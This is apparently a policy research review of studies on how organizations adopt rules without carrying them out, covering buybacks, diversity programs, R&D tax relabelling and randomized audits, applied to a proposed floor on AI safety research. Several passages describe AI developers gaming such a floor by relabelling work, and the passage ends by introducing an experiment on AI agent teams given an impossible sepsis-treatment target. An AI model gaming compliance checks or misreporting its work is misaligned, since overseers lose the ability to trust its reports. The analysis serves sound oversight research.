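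Learning may not be the reason that companies with shared directors treat their plans alike, since those companies may resemble each other in ways that the control variables miss. An unfilled plan is also weaker evidence of decoupling than an unperformed safety check, because the plan permits purchases without promising them by any date. A company may hold back because its share price has risen or a lawsuit has used up its cash. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are largely random and so unlikely to explain a pattern across hundreds of companies. That is a fair defence of the pattern, but it doesn't establish how much of the 91% left unbought in an average year companies ever meant to buy.

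Contrary to the usual assumption about outside pressure, companies carried out less of their buyback plans when pension funds, banks and other institutional investors owned more of their stock, even though these investors had pushed for buybacks. This result loses significance in the fullest model, so it is weak evidence. Still, there is no sign here that the investors who asked for the policy then checked whether companies carried it out. Companies followed their policies most closely when the board had some independence from the person who stood to lose by the policy, and when board members had not seen other companies get away with doing nothing.

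### Unused pay plans and the stock market's response

A long-term incentive plan ties part of a chief executive's pay to the company's performance over several years, so that the chief executive gains when shareholders do. It also makes pay less certain, which gives the chief executive a reason to prefer a plan that the company adopts but doesn't use. In an earlier study, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that many adopted plans they barely or never used. According to the 2001 article, companies granted no shares at all in 54% of the plans.

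The gap between adopting a plan and using it was more common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had performed badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later adopters seem to have wanted the legitimacy of having one, as Meyer and Rowan's account would predict. A safety research floor would put every developer in the position of a late adopter, since even companies with no interest in the research would have to report it.

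Using data from over 400 corporations across ten years, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) found that share prices rose when companies adopted incentive plans, even if the companies never put them into effect. This happened even though investors had money at stake and could read the companies' filings. The 2001 article suggests why the error could last. An investor who suspects that a plan is empty still has to guess whether other investors suspect it too, and if earlier announcements raised share prices, the sensible guess is that the next one will as well. Finance researchers had published many studies of why buyback announcements raised prices, but during those years none of them considered that the company might not buy the shares.

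The 1998 study also found that adopting a plan symbolically made other reforms less likely, including reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. So an empty policy can do more harm than no policy, because it satisfies people who would otherwise have pushed for something stronger. In AI policy, a minimum requirement for safety research that developers met only on paper could weaken the case for stricter rules on releasing models. This extrapolates from executive pay, where the outsiders were dispersed shareholders with little reason to investigate. A regulator with auditors might be harder to satisfy.

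Like the buyback data, these records cannot show whether managers meant to ignore a plan or the board was keeping it in reserve. They do show that companies were rewarded when they announced a plan, which left them little to gain by carrying it out.

### Diversity programs with and without someone responsible

Companies chose their buyback and pay plans, even if investors pressed for them. Affirmative action plans are closer to a required function, because US equal opportunity law has required federal contractors to write them since 1971. Each year, the employer compares its workforce with the labor market and sets goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities. The rules also require the employer to put a staff member in charge who has "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management".

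Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared these plans with six other diversity measures at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They asked personnel managers when each workplace had adopted each measure, and matched the answers to employers' annual reports to the government on the race and sex of their workers. They compared each workplace with itself before and after adoption, so stable differences between workplaces, such as a long-standing commitment to diversity, cannot explain the result.

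Kalev and colleagues sorted the measures by how they are supposed to work. Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff make someone responsible for progress. Training and evaluations are meant to reduce managers' bias, and networking and mentoring programs are meant to reduce the isolation of women and minority workers. The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belongs to each demographic group.

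| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking programs | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
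| Mentoring programs | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

Some of these percentage increases look large because the starting shares were small. A diversity committee raised the share of Black women among managers from 1.4% to about 1.8% in the average workplace that set one up. Still, only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. By 2002, just 19% of the workplaces had a committee and 11% had full-time staff, while 39% offered training, which can be expensive and did little.

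The other measures worked better where a person or committee had the job of noticing whether anything changed. Mentoring programs made no clear difference to Black women in workplaces with none of the three responsibility structures, but raised their odds by about 35% in workplaces with at least one. Training also helped white women somewhat in these workplaces.

Affirmative action plans, the measure that federal rules required, had the smallest effects of the three responsibility structures. One explanation is that an employer who voluntarily appoints a committee is more committed than one who writes a plan to qualify for a contract. Despite the requirement, 7% of the contractors in the sample never had a plan.

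Becoming a federal contractor, and so coming under the rules, did not increase the share of managers from any of the three groups, but a compliance review, in which officials examined a contractor's record, raised the odds by about 8% for both white women and Black men. Some programs also worked better under federal rules. For white women, diversity training was followed by an 11% rise in the odds at contractors and a 9% fall at other employers. Kalev and colleagues think this is probably because contractors usually put someone in charge of compliance.

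The main weakness is that employers chose when to adopt most of these measures. A new director who cared about diversity might set up a committee and start promoting more women in the same year, and the committee would appear to have caused the promotions. Kalev and colleagues checked for this by testing whether change had begun two or three years before adoption and by repeating the analysis on adopters only, and the results held. These checks make a hidden cause less likely, but they could miss one that arrived in the same year as the committee. Personnel managers also had to report dates going back decades, although dropping the years before 1990 made little difference. Unlike Westphal and Zajac, Kalev and colleagues found no advantage for early adopters.

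This study has no measure of implementation. It links the existence of a committee to the number of managers from each group, but doesn't record how often the committee met or whether anyone took its advice. A poor result for training could therefore mean that managers attended and learned nothing useful, which is means–ends decoupling, or that sessions were recorded but never held. For diversity, outsiders can at least look at the count of managers. Safety research has no equally simple count of harms prevented, so a person in charge of it would have a harder time noticing that a program was failing.

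### Chief risk officers and derivatives

Appointing a senior executive to oversee risk can also backfire. Around 2000, regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking at banks, and many banks appointed a chief risk officer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, ask why banks then greatly increased their holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a group of borrowers repays its loans.

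Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a summary for people in the industry, describes data on the 157 largest US banks. It reports as the main finding that banks with a chief risk officer were much more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms, the first of which is how the new officers understood their job. Risk managers had gained standing inside banks by presenting themselves as able to raise profits, and they came to state their aim as maximizing risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. In an American Sociological Association release, Pernell explains that they came to see the banks' financial cushions as a margin that did nothing for shareholders. Derivatives let a bank take as much risk as the rules allowed. An officer could therefore do the job well by this standard and still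 leave the bank with less protection against a bad year.

The second mechanism involves a bank's other managers, who could assume that someone was taking care of risk once the bank had a senior officer for it. Pernell suggests in an article from the University of Toronto that they then had less reason to police their own behaviour. Psychologists have described a similar effect in individuals, called moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel freer to behave badly.

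Banks did not appoint these officers at random. A bank that planned to expand into complex derivatives would have had good reason to hire someone who understood them, and its records would then show the same sequence, an appointment followed by larger holdings. The second mechanism is especially hard to establish from holdings because it depends on how carefully trading-desk managers monitored themselves.

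Diversity staff and chief risk officers both had assigned responsibilities, but diversity staff moved their organizations towards the regulators' goal, while chief risk officers apparently moved theirs away from it. A plausible reason is that employers had to report the race and sex of their managers to the government every year, so diversity staff could not easily substitute another goal. Risk is harder to measure, which left the risk officers more room to redefine success. An AI company could make the same substitution if it came to judge its head of safety on how quickly models passed their release tests. The company would still have filled the post and spent the budget, and the head of safety might sincerely believe that safety required faster testing.

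### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

Environmental regulators have often let companies find and correct their own violations, partly because inspectors cannot be everywhere. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study when US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to regulate themselves. They compared these commitments with the facilities' later compliance.

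Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible, since regulators can inspect often without threatening sanctions, and a company that commits only to escape a penalty has less reason to follow through once it has made the promise. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on companies' willingness to do the right thing but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

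The weakness is again selection. Regulators threaten facilities they already suspect, so a threat may indicate that a facility was already bad rather than undermine a good facility's motives. Regulators also choose which facilities to watch closely, and only randomized inspections could remove that choice.

*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) also found that monitoring matters. It studied firms in China certified to standards from ISO, an international body whose standards cover matters such as quality control and environmental management. All the firms had passed an audit to get certified, but their day-to-day compliance varied with their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, the sanctions they expected, and their own abilities. Since ability affected compliance, some of the shortfall was probably due to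 a lack of capacity.

The finding about poor compliers is the most awkward one for a required minimum of safety research. The developers that most need the requirement are the least likely to honour its purpose on their own, so a regulator could not infer much about the others from the good behaviour of companies that had supported the rule. Monitoring the whole industry would also help because a developer that expects its rivals to cheat has a commercial reason to cheat too.

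### Courts that accept the structure as proof

Organizations can obey or evade the law, but they also shape what it comes to mean, according to Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity. Anti-discrimination law forbids discrimination but barely specifies what employers must do to prevent it. Employers respond by adopting grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. People inside the company come to regard these structures as signs of fair treatment, and lawyers and judges later do the same.

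Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned such structures and whether judges deferred to them by treating their presence as evidence of compliance. Deference grew over time. It was most likely when the employees who sued had little clout, and when the legal question depended on something a judge could not observe directly.

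An employer's intentions, for example, can't be observed. If a company promotes far fewer women than men, a judge can look at the numbers, but if one woman says that her manager passed her over because of her sex, the judge has to infer the motive from the surrounding facts. A well-run grievance procedure is one of those facts, and it is easier to document than the motive. Krieger, Best and Edelman examined who won in the same set of opinions and found that employers won much more often when judges deferred to the structures without examining whether they worked.

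The sample includes only disputes that reached a written opinion, and many others settle or never reach a court. Some employers with good procedures may also have deserved to win, so a high rate of employer victories is not by itself evidence of a mistake. Edelman and colleagues object to treating the mere presence of a procedure as evidence in the employer's favor, which protects a company whose procedure is empty as well as one whose procedure is good. This is more worrying because, during much of the same period, employers were defending themselves in court by citing diversity training, which did little to change who became a manager.

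A court or regulator enforcing a safety research floor would have to judge many things it could not directly observe. It is far harder to judge whether a team's research was adequate to the risks of the next model than whether the team existed, had a qualified head and published a policy. If the statute left adequacy undefined, developers and their lawyers would be the first to define it, and their definition could become the legal standard. Recoupling would become less likely over time, because a company could cite earlier rulings that had accepted the same structure. Practice is more likely to follow policy where judges ask for evidence that a procedure changed someone's decision, such as complaints that the company upheld against its own managers.

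### Motive and the quality of the work

These studies are good at showing which companies carry out a policy and under what conditions, but researchers have to infer why. A board that leaves a buyback plan unfilled may have meant to mislead investors, or it may have changed its mind when it found a better use for the money. The association between powerful chief executives and unfilled plans makes self-interest a reasonable explanation on average, but it doesn't show which companies acted from self-interest. A regulator would need to know why a particular company didn't follow through, because a lack of capacity and a lack of will call for different remedies.

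Differences in quality are a more serious problem for research than for the policies in these studies. Shares of a company's stock are interchangeable, so buying 40% of the authorized shares completes exactly 40% of the program. But a GPU-hour spent carefully testing whether a model deceives its users would count the same towards a floor as one spent repeating a known result. A company could use all the hours it reserved, for a decoupling score of zero, while its research got worse. Even the diversity figures, which measure results, combine nearly all managers above first-line supervisors in one category, so they would not show whether a company promoted women to its senior ranks or kept them at the bottom of management.

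Researchers select companies that have adopted a policy, so they also tend to miss organizations that do the work without one. A small AI company might have no safety department and still delay a release because an engineer found a serious fault. It would look worse in a database of formal structures than a company with a large safety department that nobody consulted.

Another limit would appear only once a floor on safety research was in force. Nobody penalized a company for buying back too few of its own shares, so it had little reason to distort the number. Under a floor, the reported share of safety research would become the test of compliance, and a developer that fell just short could reclassify a few projects more cheaply than start new ones. Companies near a research-spending threshold in the tax code already face that choice.

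## Tax records from firms facing a minimum research share

Since 2008, a large Chinese company has been able to pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25% if it reports research and development (R&D) spending of at least 3% of its sales. This is the closest measured parallel to a required minimum for AI safety research, because the company's tax rate depends on a research share that it reports itself. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax returns to estimate how much of the reported research was real.

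The tax break is part of a program called InnoCom. Before 2008, the minimum research share was 5% for every company, and the ordinary tax rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33%. A 2008 reform lowered the ordinary rate to 25% and set the minimum research share by company size: 6% for companies with annual sales under 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4% for those with sales up to 200 million yuan, and 3% for larger ones. A company must also sell mainly high-tech products, employ enough graduates and research staff, apply for the status and go through a special audit.

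### Bunching at the threshold

The lower rate applies to all of a company's profit, so a small change in reported research can save a lot of tax. For example, a hypothetical company with sales of 100 million yuan, research spending of 3.5 million and a profit of 10 million is below its 4% threshold, so it pays 2.5 million in tax and keeps 7.5 million. If it spends another 500,000 on research, its profit falls to 9.5 million, but it pays only 1.425 million in tax and keeps 8.075 million, which is more than before even if the research is worthless. If it instead relabels 500,000 of existing office costs as research, its profit stays at 10 million and it keeps 8.5 million.

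A similar company that spent only 2 million on research would need another 2 million to qualify. It would then keep 6.8 million, less than before, so it would stay where it was unless the research paid for itself or it was willing to relabel on a large scale. (The example leaves out the cost of certification and the several years of research spending that the program requires.)

Companies near a threshold therefore tend to cluster just above it and thin out just below it, which economists call bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of companies at each research share, using only companies far enough from the threshold to be unaffected by it. The curve estimates how many companies would have reported each share without the threshold. Suppose it predicts 100 companies between 3% and 4% and 80 between 4% and 5%, but the tax returns contain 60 and 120. Then about 40 companies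 have moved up. If they would otherwise have reported 3.5% on average and now report 4%, the average research share across all 180 companies has risen by about 3% in relative terms.

Chen and colleagues had tax returns from about 300,000 manufacturers a year for 2008 to 2011, of which about 8% reported any R&D. Companies bunched at research shares of 3%, 4% and 6%, and each size group bunched only at its own threshold. In survey data from before the reform, companies bunched only at 5%. Large foreign-owned companies, which had their own low tax rates, did not bunch until the reform removed those rates, and then bunched at 3%. It is hard to think of a cause other than the tax break that would explain all of these patterns.

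In 2011, the program raised reported research by about 25% among large companies in the range around the threshold, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones. These figures include companies that did not move to the threshold. They also include relabelling, since bunching shows only that companies changed what they reported.

### How office costs exposed relabelling

Chinese accounting rules helped to distinguish real increases in research from relabeled expenses. The rules count R&D as an administrative expense, along with office salaries, business travel and equipment, but tax returns list it separately. A company that relabels office salaries as research raises its R&D figure and lowers its other administrative expenses by the same amount, whereas a company that really does more research can raise its R&D figure without lowering the others.

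Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research they needed to report. It was 1.3% of sales for medium-sized companies and 1.4% for small ones. The researchers found no such drop when they tested a size group at another group's threshold, and no sign that companies moved costs from outside the administrative category. Companies also didn't seem to understate their sales, which would have raised their research share too. Inventing expenses would have been difficult, because the tax authority holds invoices from a company's business partners.

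The drop has other possible explanations. Some companies may have found real research that they had been counting as overhead, while others may have cut office costs to pay for laboratories. Companies just above a threshold also differ from those just below it, so the drop does not measure the program's effect directly. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company chooses between doing more research, relabelling and staying below the threshold. They fitted it to the tax returns of large companies, which do more than 80% of the research.

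According to the model, relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the R&D that companies reported when they responded to the program. A company reporting exactly 3% of sales would on average have spent about 2.3% on research. The relabelled share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Companies that found it hardest to expand research relabelled the most. The expected cost of getting caught was low for small overstatements but rose steeply as they grew.

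The program also increased real research, with the median company that responded raising its actual R&D by 16.4%. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real R&D raises productivity (output for given inputs) by 9%, within the 2% to 17% range found in earlier studies, mostly of richer countries. The program raised productivity by about 0.8% for the average company in the affected range. Relabelling may partly explain why earlier researchers found low returns to Chinese R&D. If a quarter of reported research spending is really office salaries, the gains from the other three quarters look small relative to the reported total.

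The 24.2% figure is less certain than it looks, because nobody inspected the companies' projects to see how much of the drop in administrative expenses was genuine. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of it was, their other estimates barely changed. I am more confident that a substantial minority of the reported increase was relabelled than I am in the exact figure.

Relabelling depended on the size of the reward and on enforcement. In simulations with a 6% threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues also compared the program with an ordinary tax credit, which gives every company some relief on additional research. The credit was a much cheaper way to get more research if nobody relabelled, but it was more expensive than the program if companies relabelled 24% of what they reported. The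 two cost the same at about 14%. The reasoning is that a credit spreads inspectors over every company that claims it, whereas a threshold lets them concentrate on companies that apply for the special status.

### Random checks of British claims

Only one part of Britain's R&D tax relief, a scheme for loss-making small and medium-sized companies, requires a minimum research share. Other companies can claim for qualifying research however little they spend on it, so relabelling other spending as research can be profitable at any level. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays out about £8 billion a year through the relief. In 2023, HMRC said it screened every claim for risk but could examine only a limited number in detail. These checks catch bad claims but do not show how common they are, so HMRC began opening enquiries into randomly chosen claims from small and medium-sized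 companies.

ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported that the first results, for 2020–21, raised the estimate of error and fraud from 3.6% to 16.7% of the relief. In the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, the estimate rose from 5.5% to 24.4%, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). The old and new estimates covered the same claims and differed only in method.

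In a later round, described in HMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), officials sampled 350 claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024, taking proportionally more of the large ones. They had finished 334 enquiries when they made the estimate, and 109 of those claims (33%) included spending that did not qualify. They used the caseworkers' expectations for the 16 unfinished cases and scaled up the total to allow for errors that the caseworkers had missed. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that 77% of ordinary compliance checks that year, most of them on claims that looked risky, led to a correction. A regulator that inspected only suspicious companies could easily overestimate how common violations are across the industry.

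These are the estimated rates of error and fraud, as a share of the relief:

| Year | Small-company scheme | Main scheme | All R&D relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 2024–25 (projected) | 11.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 2025–26 (projected) | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The British small-company rate for 2020–21 is close to the Chinese estimate of 24.2% only by coincidence. The Chinese figure is the share of reported research that was relabelled, inferred from accounts. The British figure is the share of relief that companies should not have received, and it includes honest mistakes as well as relabelling.

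In its random enquiries, HMRC judged 49% of small and medium-sized companies' claims for 2021–22 fully correct. In another 21%, companies had done some qualifying research but claimed too much, and in the remaining 30% they had done none. Fewer than 10% of the cases had signs of fraud. Hotels and caterers were the worst sector, with 91% of the value of their claims invalid, compared with 15% in manufacturing. For companies claiming for the first time, the figure was 64%.

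Many of these companies probably didn't think of themselves as doing research until someone suggested it. In an illustrative case from HMRC, an agent persuades a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as R&D. The restaurant receives £4,000, and the agent takes £1,600 of it. A year later, the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest.

### What happened after Britain tightened its checks

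HMRC increased its staff working on R&D compliance from about 100 in 2020–21 to over 500 by 2024, and the share of claims it checked rose from 10% to 17% in one year. From August 2023, companies had to describe their projects on a digital form and name an officer responsible for the claim. Before then, about half had sent no supporting information. Later rules stopped most agents from receiving their clients' payments directly, an arrangement that had made it easier for agents to profit from inflated claims.

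Claims from small and medium-sized companies fell by 23% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The value of claims fell most for those covering less than £20,000 of spending and for those from hospitality, arts and entertainment, where HMRC would not expect much research. The decline has continued, with total claims falling by 17% in 2024–25 while the relief claimed rose by 5%, to £8.2 billion (Ingham, 2026, *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent*). This is roughly what one would expect if many of the companies that stopped claiming had been making small, doubtful claims.

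The error rate probably did fall, but the table makes the size of the fall look more certain than it is. The steepest drop came in 2022–23, when HMRC also changed its accounting basis, as ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* points out. The next fall in the small-company rate, from 14.7% to 11.1%, could be due to chance. For all R&D relief in 2023–24, the plausible range for the error rate is 3.8% to 11.1%. The last two rows are projections that assume almost no further change in small companies' behaviour, so the fall to 5.3% comes mainly from more of the relief going to large companies, which make fewer errors. Similarly, the main scheme's rate rises in 2025–26 because many small companies moved into that scheme when HMRC merged the two.

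The low error and fraud rates for large companies also deserve some caution. HMRC based its 2022–23 estimate of 0.8% on assumptions. Its 2023–24 estimate, based on experienced caseworkers' review of 106 actual claims, was 1.3%. The National Audit Office, which audits government accounts, still qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because of error and fraud in R&D relief.

Stricter checks can also drive away companies that do real research, as the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) warned. An average check took 246 days in 2023–24. Complaints to HMRC about its R&D checks doubled that year to 423, and it upheld nearly half of those it decided. HMRC's figures measure relief that companies should not have received, so they do not show how many honest companies stopped claiming.

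### Two differences from a safety research floor

A company can ignore a tax break. In 2011, about half of the large Chinese companies that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, as did about 80% of the small ones. The companies that responded were on average 13.5% more productive than those that did not, and they found it easier to expand their research. A legal floor would also bind companies like those that stayed below the threshold, which have the strongest reasons to relabel in Chen and colleagues' model. For this reason alone, relabelling under a floor could exceed 24%. However, there are only a few frontier AI developers, so officials could examine each one far more closely than HMRC can examine each of tens of thousands of claims.

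Safety research is also harder to define than research in general. Tax officials can usually tell laboratory costs from travel costs, and they can consult published guidelines and years of decided claims in difficult cases. An AI developer that wanted to relabel work as safety research would more likely start with other research, done by the same kind of people on the same chips. The Chinese method would not catch this. It treats a sudden drop in office costs as suspicious because a company can add research without cutting those costs. But when a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between capabilities and safety, the compute reported for capabilities falls as the compute reported for safety rises, even if the developer has only relabeled existing work.

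## Experiments on auditors, inspectors and safety leads

Chen and colleagues had to infer relabelling from office costs because nobody had inspected the companies' projects. Inspection records would have helped, but they are a poor guide to the effects of inspection because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) describes two ways this misleads. Inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspection look harmful. Inspection also looks effective when it follows an unusually bad year, because injuries usually fall after such a year whether or not an inspector comes.

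Random assignment removes both problems. If a lottery decides which of several hundred plants get a new kind of auditor, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including unrecorded traits such as how much the managers care about the rules. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the new auditing is the likely cause. The studies of self-policing under the Clean Air Act did not use random assignment.

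### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its water and air, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

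The audit rules looked strict. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, could take on at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plant owners asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them. The audits were the kind of ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan describe, except that nobody involved seems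 to have believed in them. They continued for more than a decade because a court required them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they selected at random. These plants came under new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
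- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

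The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

At the plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The pattern resembles the bunching of Chinese companies at the research threshold, but here a second measurement shows that the bunching existed only in the reports. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

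Across all pollutants, the amount of false compliance is

share of readings within the limit according to auditors − share within the limit according to repeat readings.

Under the old rules it was 28.8 percentage points. The new rules cut it by about 80%, to 5.4 points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

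About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, almost entirely because they released less water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

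The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because the board was much harder on them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was up to one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported honestly.

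### What the reform needed to work

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. They argue that each change would have been weak alone. Auditors who were paid more but not supervised could go on inventing readings. Repeat measurements would do less if auditors could still expect more business from plants for being lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

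There is some evidence on the separate parts of the reform, but it does not come from random assignment. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed plants and stayed flat at the others. At plants under the old rules, auditors also became more accurate after a recent recheck of one of their clients.

Gujarat later adopted a weaker version of the package tested in the experiment. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but as of 2019 its officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of having anyone repeat the measurements, which could expose false readings. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the few suggestions that were feasible and kept the rest for later. Two other states considered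 similar reforms but made no changes.

India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that a pooled fee is still needed so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). An earlier version of the paper (2014) calls this a success by process measures, since the plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but the board identified no more of the extreme polluters. The board normally focused on plants it expected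 to be dirty and visited some of them up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the board's information was poor. An agency required to double its inspections could therefore meet the target and still miss the worst offenders.

### Random inspections of workplaces

In California, random inspections did seem to make workplaces safer. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect. Writing in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They matched employers by industry and region, and by size when there was a choice.

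The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims because the injury logs that employers must keep can be misleading. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. After the federal agency fined a few large manufacturers for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. Similarly, an AI developer that started looking harder for dangerous behaviour in its models might report more of it, and a regulator that penalized the increase would discourage developers from looking.

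Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26%, or about $6,600 a year for the average employer in the study. Costs may have fallen more than injuries because inspections mainly prevented serious injuries, but both estimates are imprecise. The data are compatible with a reduction of only about 2% in injuries and 8% in costs.

The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment. Employment rose by an estimated 2.7% relative to the comparison group, with a plausible range from −0.5% to 5.8%, so large job losses are unlikely. The range for sales was wider, from −8.4% to 8.8%, so a sizable fall in sales can't be ruled out. About 4% of the inspected firms and 6% of the comparison firms closed during the study, a difference that could be due to chance.

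The study was not quite a randomized experiment. The US Department of Labor notes in its review of the study that the researchers did not have the list from which the state drew its random sample, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces on their list. The department therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate. However, both groups of employers knew that an inspector might come, so the comparison leaves out any effect of the threat of inspection.

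The same researchers later studied a federal program that used a real lottery to choose workplaces for inspection, with 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Being chosen reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3%, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study. The researchers had specified this analysis in advance, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It also understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of those not chosen were inspected within the next three years. In the published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, and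 that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. Inspections probably do reduce injuries, but the larger study suggests that the 26% fall in costs is an optimistic guide to their usual effect.

### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

In a more recent experiment, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied responsibility inside an organization, with AI agents in place of employees. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams. Each agent was an AI model that could write files, run programs and pass work to others. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model.

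In the first task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: to catch at least 95% of the cases, and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program that caught 27 of them without a single false alarm would still have cost

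(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

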